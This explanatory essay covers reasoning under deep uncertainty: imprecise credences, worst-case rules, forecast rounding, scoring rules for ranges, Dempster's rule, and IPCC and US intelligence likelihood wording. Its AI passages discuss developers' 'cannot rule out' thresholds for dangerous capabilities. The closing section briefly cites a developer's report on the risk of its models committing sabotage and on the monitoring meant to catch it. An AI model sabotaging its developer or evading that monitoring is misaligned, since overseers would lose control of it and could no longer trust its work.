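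Anthony DiGiovanni defended imprecise credences in several essays in 2025 and took the argument further. He argued that people have not even thought of many of the consequences that matter, so an impartial altruist may have no justification for preferring any action to any other. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post named after Elga's paper, rejects this worry because it relies on imprecise credences. The post agrees with Elga that credences should be exact.

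That reply solves only part of the problem. A person with exact credences can always rank the two charities, unless they come out equal. But Elga says his argument does not show that any body of evidence supports just one probability. Two people with the same evidence might hold different exact credences and rank the charities in opposite orders, and neither could show that the other was irrational.

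### When worst-case reasoning makes sense

Several writers have tried to specify when a worst-case rule is appropriate. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets out three conditions borrowed from John Rawls's theory of justice. First, the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have. Second, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Third, the other options have possible outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can rule out a policy by inventing a terrible outcome for it.

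The dam meets these conditions if the strengthening work is safe. The engineers can't defend a probability, the town can save at most £2 million by taking the risk, and a £100 million loss might ruin it. If the work may be dangerous, strengthening no longer guarantees an acceptable outcome, so there is no longer a case for using maxmin.

A long halt to AI development is harder to judge. People who expect little from AI in the near future will think we lose little by waiting. Cowen, who hopes AI will help with other existential risks, would deny that the gains forgone are minor. Gardiner's conditions can't settle this disagreement, but they show that it is about the benefits of AI as well as the danger. Someone could accept that the probability of catastrophe is unknown and that the catastrophe would be intolerable, and still reject the halt.

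The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more critical of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, rules out every option, because regulation and doing nothing may both cause serious harm. He still allowed a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. In those cases, a government might reasonably try to eliminate the worst outcome, provided it also considers what the precaution costs, whether something cheaper would work, and what new risks the precaution creates.

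These conditions make the worst-case rule less distinctive by bringing it closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Without them, however, the rule's recommendations would depend almost entirely on who describes the most frightening scenario.

### What insurers and policymakers do

The people who make such decisions seem to dislike ambiguity. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Berger and Bosetti tested participants at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris and found that policymakers generally preferred known probabilities to unknown ones.

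In a 2011 experiment, Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurance professionals to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. The risk was described by a definite probability, a range that experts agreed on, or exact figures that differed between groups of experts. The insurers wanted higher premiums in the two ambiguous cases than when the probability was definite. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when the experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range, but for house fires they tended to charge less. The price can therefore depend on the source of the uncertainty as well as the width of the range.

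An insurer that cared only about its average profit would still have two reasons to charge more when a probability is uncertain, so higher premiums don't prove that insurers follow a worst-case rule. First, an insurer that covers many houses against the same hurricane could lose on all of them at once if its estimate is too low, so it needs more capital in reserve. Second, an insurer that underestimates a risk will attract more customers than one that overestimates it.

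People also avoid ambiguity when it can only help them. Suppose you draw a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, put it back, and draw again. You win if the two colours match. If the share of red balls is r, your chance of winning is r² + (1 − r)², which is 50% if half the balls are red and higher for any other mixture. An urn with an unknown mixture is therefore at least as good as one known to be half red. Yet people often choose the half-red urn when money is at stake. Maxmin can't explain that choice, because the worst case is the same for both urns.

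The common dislike of ambiguity is therefore weak evidence that any of these rules is right. But it does suggest that a government claiming to follow the best estimate may be giving extra weight to the worst one, and that it would help to say openly how much extra weight.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Some AI developers already use something close to a worst-case rule. They decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice cause severe biological harm, and commit to stricter safeguards for any model that has them. Tests often fail to show whether a model has these abilities. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold for them. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached its highest danger level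 for cyberattacks.

The rule is sensible if the safeguards are cheap. Safeguards are worth having above a threshold probability, which depends on their cost and on how much harm they would prevent. A developer that follows maxmin compares this threshold with the top of its range. If the safeguards cost a thousandth of the expected harm from an unprotected model with the ability, and prevent half of that harm, the threshold is 0.2%. The developer should then consider the ability "ruled out" only if it is confident that the probability is below 0.2%. If the safeguards instead cost a tenth of the harm, the threshold is 20%, and the developer could release the model without them on much weaker evidence.

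"Cannot rule out" means little unless the developer says what would count as ruling something out. Taken literally, the phrase applies to every model, because any test might be flawed. A developer in a hurry could instead treat a 5% chance as negligible. On Hill's principle, the standard should rise with the stakes, so that ruling out the highest danger level takes more confidence than ruling out a lower one.

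Under this rule, uncertainty leads to stricter safeguards, so a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to pay for better tests. It would have a reason to avoid testing if safeguards applied only after someone had proved the danger. The benefit depends on who judges the tests, because a company may accept weak evidence that its own model is safe.

Cyberattacks are a harder case than biology because restricting the model may do more harm. A model that refuses to find security flaws for attackers may also refuse to find them for the people who would repair them. Nobody knows how much damage that would cause, so restricting the model involves ambiguity, as releasing it does. A developer that considers only the worst case for release may therefore choose the more dangerous option. Giving full access only to defenders whose identity it has checked could reduce the worst case for both options.

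## Precise numbers, ranges and statements of ignorance compared

An engineer might express the same opinion as "12%", "about 10%", "5–25%" or "we have hardly any evidence either way". Each answer leaves out information that another would include, and a developer or town council that hears only one of them cannot recover the rest by applying a decision rule.

### A number and how far it might move

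Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about forecasting, argues that people should not round their estimates to show that they are unsure. Someone whose best guess is 12% should say 12%, and then say how resilient the guess is. In one of his examples, the forecaster gives a 12% chance of a famine in South Sudan this year and adds that five more hours of work would probably move the estimate by about six percentage points. In another, the forecaster says 12% and gives a 95% chance that the median answer of a group of superforecasters would lie between 0 and 45%.

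An aid agency can use the first wording to decide whether to spend the five hours. Suppose the work would move the estimate to either 6% or 18%, with equal probability. If preparing for a famine is worthwhile only above 15%, the agency should not prepare on the present estimate of 12%, but the work has an even chance of changing that decision. If preparing is worthwhile only above 20%, the work can't change the decision and the agency can skip it. Neither "about 10%" nor "12%" alone would help the agency decide whether to do the work.

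Rounding also affects later calculations. Rounding 12% to 10% lowers an estimate by a sixth, and rounding three such probabilities before multiplying them lowers the product by 42%. The error is worse for small risks. Rounding to the nearest 10% turns everything below 5% into zero, and rounding to the nearest 1% does the same to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI. It is better to round such a figure to one significant figure, which here gives 0.4%.

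One reader objected that a man in a pub who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker is an expert because the number is so exact, but wouldn't assume this if he heard "10%". Lewis replied that saying "roughly 12%" might help, and that if listeners are going to fix on the first number they hear, it may as well be the best one available. Another reader suspected that the exact figure would give a false impression of certainty even with a statement of resilience attached, but admitted having no evidence of how strong the effect is.

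Lewis accepts that precision is sometimes a waste of words, as when people going to the shops say how soon they will be back. He also accepts that "roughly 10%" may give some listeners a more accurate idea of what the speaker thinks than "12%" would. A colleague who will use the number in a calculation should still get the 12%.

### What rounding costs

Past forecasts can help show whether the extra digits contain any information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters were volunteers who answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

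Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. These are the average increases in error:

| Scale after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
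| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Three bins | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Two bins | 31% | 15% | 562% |

The superforecasters, who were the best 2% of each year's participants, lost by far the most from rounding. Their losses look large partly because they had so little error to begin with. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier penalty of 0.0001. Moving the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, makes the penalty about fifty times larger, although 7% would still have been a good forecast. On the median question, rounding to seven bins increased the superforecasters' error by only 10%.

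More skilled forecasters benefited more from precision, and so did people who had received an hour's training or worked in a team. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once skill was taken into account. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Lewis argues that a superforecaster's distinction between 12% and 13% can still be useful, because a distinction can improve forecasts slightly on average even if it is too weak to show up in a statistical test.

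The results for forecasts of 0–14% are the most relevant to catastrophes, and they are mixed. Replacing these forecasts with 7% increased the superforecasters' median error by 32%. For all forecasters together, it reduced the median error by 0.5%, and the median improvement was 7.5% under the logarithmic score. Rounding probably helped because it reduced overconfidence, as too many people had given 0% or 1% to events that then happened. An exact small probability is therefore useful if the forecaster has a good record, but otherwise it may be worse than a rough figure.

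The study can't settle much about extinction. Its forecasts were for 76 days ahead on average, and 380 questions are far too few to show whether someone's one in a million should have been one in a thousand. It shows that people can make finer distinctions about world politics than their critics thought, but not that anyone's 3% for extinction by AI is better than someone else's 1%. Even so, seven equal bins would be a bad format for such estimates, because 0.1% and 10% would both fall in the lowest bin even though they call for very different precautions.

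### An asteroid at 3.1%

A precise estimate can be sound even if everyone expects it to change soon. In December 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. According to Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all*, the estimated chance rose from 1.2% to 2.3% and 2.6% before peaking at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sends a notification when the chance of an impact passes 1%. According to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026), the estimate had fallen well below that threshold by the end of February.

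None of these figures was a mistake. When astronomers know an asteroid's orbit only roughly, its possible positions on the day of the potential impact form a long streak. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line through the Earth, which is about 13,000 km wide. A 1.2% chance of impact then means the line is about 1.1 million km long, and a 3.1% chance means it is about 420,000 km long. New observations shorten the line. As long as the Earth is still on it, the Earth takes up a larger share of it and the probability rises. Usually the line eventually becomes too short to reach the Earth, and the probability drops to zero.

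Imagine 1,000 asteroids that each have a 1.2% chance of hitting the Earth. About twelve will hit, and the estimates for those twelve must all pass through 3.1% on their way to 100%. If the later estimates are also right, those twelve are 3.1% of all the asteroids whose estimates reach 3.1%, so about 390 of the 1,000 reach it. This means that when the estimate was 1.2%, there was already about a 39% chance that it would rise to 3.1%, and nearly all the asteroids that reach 3.1% still miss.

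A range would have been a poor way to report this probability. There was a 97% chance of a miss, so a 90% range for where the estimate would eventually settle would have been just 0%, leaving out an impact, the one outcome worth preparing for. "3.1%, and further observations will probably bring it down to nearly zero" gives the planner the right number for a decision made today and a reason to wait if waiting would do little harm.

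Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until observations in February 2026 reduced that to zero, according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon and won't hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

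Someone's P(doom) may be no more resilient than the 3.1% was, but there is no telescope that will settle it on a known date.

### How a score can reward honesty

Forecasters also need a reason to say what they think. For single numbers, a good scoring rule can provide one. A rule is proper if forecasters expect to score at least as well by reporting their actual credence as by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if they expect any other report to score worse.

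The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster's credence is p and the report is q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty.

Small changes can destroy this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, the expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p). For anyone whose credence p is below 50%, this falls as the reported probability q falls, so the best report is zero. A forecaster who believed there was a 15% chance of catastrophe would do best by reporting 0%.

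### Scoring a range

Now suppose one forecaster gives a 15% chance of catastrophe, and another says "10–90%" and means it as an imprecise credence. To compare them, someone has to turn the range into a penalty. There are several ways to do this with the Brier score:

| Forecast | Penalty if the catastrophe happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 10–90%, judged by its best value | 0.01 | 0.01 |
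| 10–90%, judged by its midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10–90%, judged by its worst value | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The range beats 15% whatever happens if it is scored by its best value, and loses whatever happens if it is scored by its worst. None of the three scoring methods encourages honesty. Using the best value gives a perfect score to anyone who says "0–100%", using the midpoint treats "10–90%" and "50%" as the same forecast, and using the worst value penalizes people for admitting any uncertainty about the probability.

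A cleverer scoring rule would not help. Suppose a rule made honesty the best policy for both kinds of forecaster. Someone whose credence is exactly 15% must then expect "15%" to score at least as well as "10–90%". Someone whose credence is 10–90% has no single expected score for each report, so for them the expected score of "10–90%" must be at least as high as that of "15%" under every probability in the range, including 15%. The two reports must therefore have equal expected scores when the probability is 15%.

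Next, we can graph how much better "10–90%" is expected to score than "15%" as the probability goes from 10% to 90%. An expected score is a weighted average of the scores for the two outcomes, so the graph is a straight line. It is at zero when the probability is 15% and can't go below zero on either side, so it must be flat. The two reports therefore get the same score as each other whether or not the catastrophe happens. The same argument works for "80%", so the rule must also score "15%" and "80%" alike, and therefore doesn't measure accuracy.

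Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no numerical score is strictly proper for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability. Singh, Chau and Muandet proved the version above, for sets of probabilities in general, in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025).

Philosophers disagree about what the 2012 theorem implies. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that credences are rational because of how close they come to the truth, and also that they can be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem to argue that he can't consistently hold both views. Others, according to Singh and colleagues, think that the lack of such a score is simply part of what it means for a belief to be imprecise.

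The result means that there is no neutral way to rank the two forecasters on their records. The one who says "15%" may have better scores only because of how the judge chose to treat ranges. The forecasters could agree on a scoring method in advance, or the one who gives a range could supply a single number for scoring as well as the range. A person with a truly imprecise credence might object that any such number is arbitrary, as Elga did about the price of $45 for a bet on rain.

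If the forecaster instead uses the range to predict their own later opinion, someone can check it by asking them again. Lewis counts this as an advantage of his format, since a person who says "12%, but I'd expect to move by six points" can keep track of both the estimate and the expected change. Forecasters can easily cheat on the expected change because they also control the later opinion, so it is more useful for practice than for a competition with prizes.

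### Rewarding a range by lottery

Singh and colleagues got around the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. That person tells the forecaster how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging or by assuming the worst case. The forecaster then receives a share of whatever the decision earns.

This gives the forecaster no reason to lie, but if the method is fixed it gives no reason to report the whole range either. A town that follows maxmin looks only at the top of the engineers' range of 0.1–20%, so an engineer who simply said "20%" would earn just as much. The solution is for the town to choose its method at random after it has the forecast. For example, it could announce that it will draw a weight w between 0 and 1 and then act on a probability of

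w × (bottom of the range) + (1 − w) × (top of the range)

An engineer who misstates either end will then give the town a wrong probability under nearly every draw, and should expect to earn less.

This works only under two conditions. First, the engineer must judge each possible report using whatever weight the town draws. That is reasonable for someone who favours no value in the range, but the town cannot enforce it. Second, different probabilities must lead to different actions. They might if the town is deciding how thick to make the wall. If it is only deciding whether to strengthen the dam, it will do the same at 3% as at 20%, and the engineer loses nothing by reporting the wrong one. A catastrophe that nobody survives adds a further problem, because nobody can pay the forecaster afterwards.

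### The unseen sides of a die

Another option is to ask about evidence and ignorance separately. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

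The answers lead to two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, which is different from a credence. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely not stars. If someone asks for a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

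Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty that the event will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability as

p = C / (C + N)

which is the same as

p = C + I × C / (C + N)

The second form shows the assumption behind the 1/3, that the unseen sides have the same proportion of stars as the seen ones. If you instead expected half of the unseen sides to have stars, the probability would be 5/12, or 42%. If you started out thinking every proportion of stars was equally plausible, as with Vera's loss rates, each unseen side would have a 2/5 chance of a star, and the overall probability would be 37%.

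For the die, these answers are so close that the choice between them hardly matters, but it matters a great deal when there is little evidence. Lohn points out that the formula gives a probability of 0.25 for both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the catastrophe fairly unlikely. The second knows almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. Splitting the unknown part evenly leaves the first expert's probability at 25% but raises the second's to about 50%. If the second expert finds another thousandth of evidence for catastrophe, making the numbers [0.002, 0.003, 0.995], the formula's result rises from 25% to 40%.

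The formula fails when there is no evidence on one side. For an expert with [0.001, 0, 0.999], it gives a 100% probability of catastrophe, although the evidence for catastrophe is very weak. The three numbers may still describe that expert's view well, but turning them into a probability requires stating how the unknown part splits.

The extra questions could help show where people disagree. Lohn gives the example of a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. In principle, both groups could have the same Belief. The sceptics might have [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence that things will go well. Lohn thinks the two groups probably differed about the evidence for catastrophe as well, but their probabilities alone don't show this. Pearl,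 who has often criticised this approach, grants that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

However, almost any claim about a technology that nobody understands has a Plausibility near one, including the claim that it will cure every disease. Lohn expects that high values could motivate stronger policies on AI, but the same reasoning could support almost any policy, because a high value mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

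It is also unclear how an expert could measure their own ignorance. With the die, you can count the unseen sides. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but to answer that about AI, they would need to know how much there is to find out. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, treat ignorance as a separate category, which includes cases where people don't know which outcomes or mechanisms matter and where neither a probability distribution nor a range would mean anything. An expert in that position can't honestly put 0.996 on ignorance either.

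### Two witnesses and two doctors

When several people supply evidence, an analyst has to combine it. Lohn gives the example of two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If a witness is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from her testimony, so the 20% doubt about Mrs Peacock is ignorance, not evidence that Mustard is innocent.

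The usual method is Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster. It begins by multiplying the probabilities for each combination, which assumes that one witness's reliability has nothing to do with the other's:

| | Before the correction | After dividing by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Mrs Peacock is reliable (Mustard) | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Only Miss Scarlett is reliable (Plum) | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.375 |
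| Neither is reliable (unassigned) | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Both are reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | impossible |

If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable, so the rule discards that case and divides the probabilities of the other cases by their total, 0.4. The Belief that Mustard did it is 0.5, and its Plausibility is 0.625 because the unassigned 0.125 is also consistent with his guilt.

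Yager's rule, an alternative that Lohn describes, counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. This gives 0.2 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.65 unassigned. A jury might prefer this rule if the contradiction makes it doubt its whole assessment of the witnesses. If it trusts the two reliability figures, it should prefer Dempster's rule, which here is the ordinary way to update a probability after ruling out a case.

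The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised a well-known objection to Dempster's rule. Suppose two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule discards the others and assigns it a probability of 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

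A defender can reply that the conclusion follows if each doctor has really ruled out the other's diagnosis. But the doctors flatly contradict each other, which is a good reason to doubt that either diagnosis has been ruled out. If the analyst treats each doctor as only 90% reliable and assigns the rest to ignorance, the Belief in a tumour falls from 100% to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each. Zadeh's example therefore shows the danger of relying on experts who leave no room for error. A geometric mean has a similar problem, because a single answer of 0% brings it to zero.

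Lohn's examples with AI experts show how much the combined estimate depends on how the analyst interprets each expert's answer. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each answer as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has added some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against. If the analyst treats the rest as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives about 4%, lower than either expert's figure.

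Bayes' theorem would give the 4% if both experts had separate evidence and had started from 50%. If they had started from 1%, like the two inspectors who each found a crack, the same answers would combine to 81%.

Dempster's rule also assumes that the experts' evidence is independent, which is doubtful if they have read the same papers. For such experts, Lohn suggests a form of logarithmic pooling, which produces a compromise between their views. In one of his examples, two experts each put 70% on ignorance. Pooling leaves that figure at 70%, while Dempster's rule reduces it to 50% because it treats each expert's evidence as new to the other.

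## Official wording and how readers take it

After experts pool their evidence, they still have to describe the result to officials and the public, many of whom will read only a sentence of it. The United Nations' climate panel and the American intelligence agencies each use a fixed vocabulary, so that "likely" means the same thing from one report to the next. AI developers have also begun to rate catastrophic risks in words. Psychologists and economists have tested how readers respond to such wording, though mostly on subjects much less alarming than extinction.

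### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments every few years. Its authors can rate a finding on two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, part of the panel's sixth assessment in 2021, give each likelihood term a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
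|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much good evidence there is and how far the experts agree about it. "High confidence" doesn't mean 80% or any other probability. The two scales together resemble the sets of probabilities in Hill's decision rule, where a wider range goes with more confidence.

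This system follows guidance from 2010. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) reports that the panel had not updated it since, although critics complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. A diagram in the IPCC's sixth assessment still cites the 2010 guidance. Two of the three working groups for the seventh assessment are about to revise their first drafts. Governments meeting in Addis Ababa could not agree on when to publish the reports, according to UA.News' *Науковці IPCC продовжать роботу над звітами попри глухий кут*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by Climate Home News.

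One complaint is that some findings have a confidence level but no likelihood. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points to a summary on the effects of climate change in which general statements end with "(high confidence)" or "(medium confidence)". For a reader, these labels may add little more than "we think that".

### Seven verdicts on one ice sheet

Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating shelves of ice hold it in place. A warmer ocean could weaken the shelves and let the ice behind them slide into the sea much faster. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, compared what the panel's reports have said about this danger:

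| Report | Rapid loss of Antarctic ice within about a century |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Unlikely |
| 1995 | Low likelihood, though too little known to quantify the risk |
| 2001 | Very unlikely |
| 2007 | Likelihood impossible to assess |
| 2013 | Possible, but would add no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level (medium confidence) |
| 2019 | Could push sea level above the likely range (low confidence) |
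| 2021 | Together with faster losses in Greenland, could add more than a metre under high emissions; likelihood not quantified |

As scientists learned more about the ice, the panel became less willing to call a rapid collapse improbable. The change in 2007 followed observations that existing models could not explain. The 2001 projections had left out this kind of instability, so the authors based "very unlikely" on their own judgement rather than on those projections.

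In 2021 the authors estimated sea level using four methods for the ice. Two combined the results of many ice-sheet models. The third used a single Antarctic model in which tall cliffs of ice can collapse, and the fourth used the judgements of a group of experts. The authors did not average the four resulting probability distributions.

Instead, they set the ends of the combined range at the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile from any of the methods. Suppose one method's middle 66% runs from 0.6 to 0.9 metres and another's runs from 0.7 to 1.0. The combined range is 0.6–1.0 metres, and under either method the true figure has at least a 66% chance of lying inside it. The range widens as the methods' results diverge.

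The first two methods gave a likely rise of 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high, with medium confidence. After adding the other two, the panel concluded that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence. Allan and colleagues show this possibility as a dashed line above the likely range on their sea level graph. The line follows the highest 83rd percentile from any of the methods, so the most pessimistic method gives a 17% chance that the sea will rise above it, and the others give a smaller chance. The panel did not say how much weight each method deserves, so there is no single probability that the sea will rise above the line.

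Averaging would have been especially misleading for 2300. Under very high emissions, the method that includes collapsing ice cliffs gives a sea-level rise of 9.5–16.2 metres, and the other methods give 1.7–6.3 metres. An average of about 8 metres would fall between the two ranges.

The panel calls the dashed line a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline. The name is unfortunate because the official definition covers outcomes whose probability is low "or not well known". Kopp and colleagues explain that the "not well known" part matters for the ice sheets. A reader who sees only the name will reasonably think that scientists have found the probability to be low. The sentence about ruling things out has a similar problem. In *Acknowledging Uncertainty* (2004), a column in The Synergist, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman observes that "we can't rule it out" sounds as if the speaker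 is fairly sure it isn't true, while "we can't prove it" sounds as if the speaker is fairly sure it is.

A climate scientist who helped run one of the expert surveys behind the assessment noted on RealClimate (2021) that the uncertainty about the ice is only in the upward direction. Anyone who treats the likely range as the full range will therefore underestimate the danger.

### A 66% range that planners read as 90%

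National or regional experts usually adapt the panel's projections before towns use them to plan sea walls. Officials then choose a figure or two for building rules. Kopp and colleagues studied how well this process preserved the panel's meaning after the 2013 report.

That report used the range that contained 90% of its models' results, but called it only "likely", meaning about a 66% chance of containing the true figure, because its writers doubted that the models covered everything. Five regional assessments used these numbers without a panel author's help. Four of them treated the range as having a 90% probability, one used the official 66–100% definition of "likely", and none used the intended 66%. If the probability outside the range is split evenly, a planner who assumes 90% expects a 5% chance that the true figure will exceed the top of the range, instead of the intended 17%.

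In its 2013 report, the panel also warned that collapsing Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre to sea-level rise. Four of the five assessments considered extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the panel's warning as its reason. The warning was in a note to the table of projections and had no column of its own.

The main tables and figures of the full 2021 report show the low-confidence projections beside the medium-confidence ones. Maryland's experts had earlier moved their less certain projections out of the table and into the text because they worried that readers would treat both sets as equally reliable. Kopp and colleagues expect the 2021 approach to help, but say that someone needs to test whether it does. All of them have taken part in the panel's work, and several helped write the 2021 chapter.

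California's 2018 guidance recommended that planners use the 83rd percentile for projects that could tolerate some risk, and an extreme scenario with no assigned probability for projects that could tolerate almost none. This is close to Hill's principle that higher stakes call for a wider range.

Critics suspect that the panel's summaries make the findings sound worse. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, describes a preprint by Galiani and colleagues, who used three language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the panel's reports and from newspapers. They scored each later version from −2 to +2 for how far it moved towards the severe end of the original range. Between the technical summaries and the summaries for policymakers, the average shift was 4–13% of the maximum. The result is preliminary, since the data were not yet available when Pielke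 wrote. Some emphasis on the severe end may be justified, because a planner deciding how high to build a wall needs the top of the range more than the bottom.

### Fifty-fifty in Abbottabad

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the work, had odds of about 65% in mind. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, their answers went from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed a fixed scale, and the agencies eventually adopted one. Under a 2015 directive, American analysts use these ranges, shown here beside the climate panel's:

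| Term | US intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The agencies also state how confident they are in a judgement. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them, but the climate panel routinely puts both in one sentence.

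Neither scale is much use for very small probabilities. The climate panel's lowest term covers everything from 1% down to zero, so one in a hundred and one in a billion get the same label. The American scale stops at "almost no chance", which means 1–5%.

In the spring of 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send soldiers. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from 30–40% to 95%. Obama found the discussion confusing and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

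Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser used this case in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), where they argued that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure that is clearer and no less accurate. A town needs the same averaging to make one decision about a dam, and someone with an imprecise credence would reject it for the same reasons. The average of the lowest and highest estimates was 62–68%, not 50%. The difference would have mattered if a raid had been worthwhile only above 60%. Obama ordered the raid anyway, so his threshold must have been lower. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show that 95% was the best estimate.

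Sandman recommends that anyone who says "50-50" explain whether the evidence is evenly balanced or there is no evidence. Obama's remark fits neither case. He had a good deal of evidence but was troubled by his advisers' disagreement about it.

Friedman and Zeckhauser later separated three things that people mean by confidence, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018):

- how reliable the available evidence is
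- how widely reasonable people's estimates differ
- how far the estimate is likely to move if new information arrives.

An asteroid's 3.1% chance of impact is a reliable and widely accepted estimate, but everyone expects it to change within weeks. Estimates of P(doom) are unreliable and disputed, though some may hardly change for years. "Low confidence" could describe either. Only the expected change shows whether waiting is worthwhile, and Lewis's statements of resilience are also meant to convey it. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions differently depending on whether they heard about reliability, agreement or expected change. This suggests that officials can use the distinctions when somebody explains them.

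### How low is "low"?

Anthropic publishes a document called a system card with each major model. It rated the risk of catastrophe as "very low" in a card from July 2026 and as "low" in one from September 2026. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, the company had called the risk very low but not completely negligible. It supported that judgement with an argument about the model's abilities and the company's monitoring, and gave no probability.

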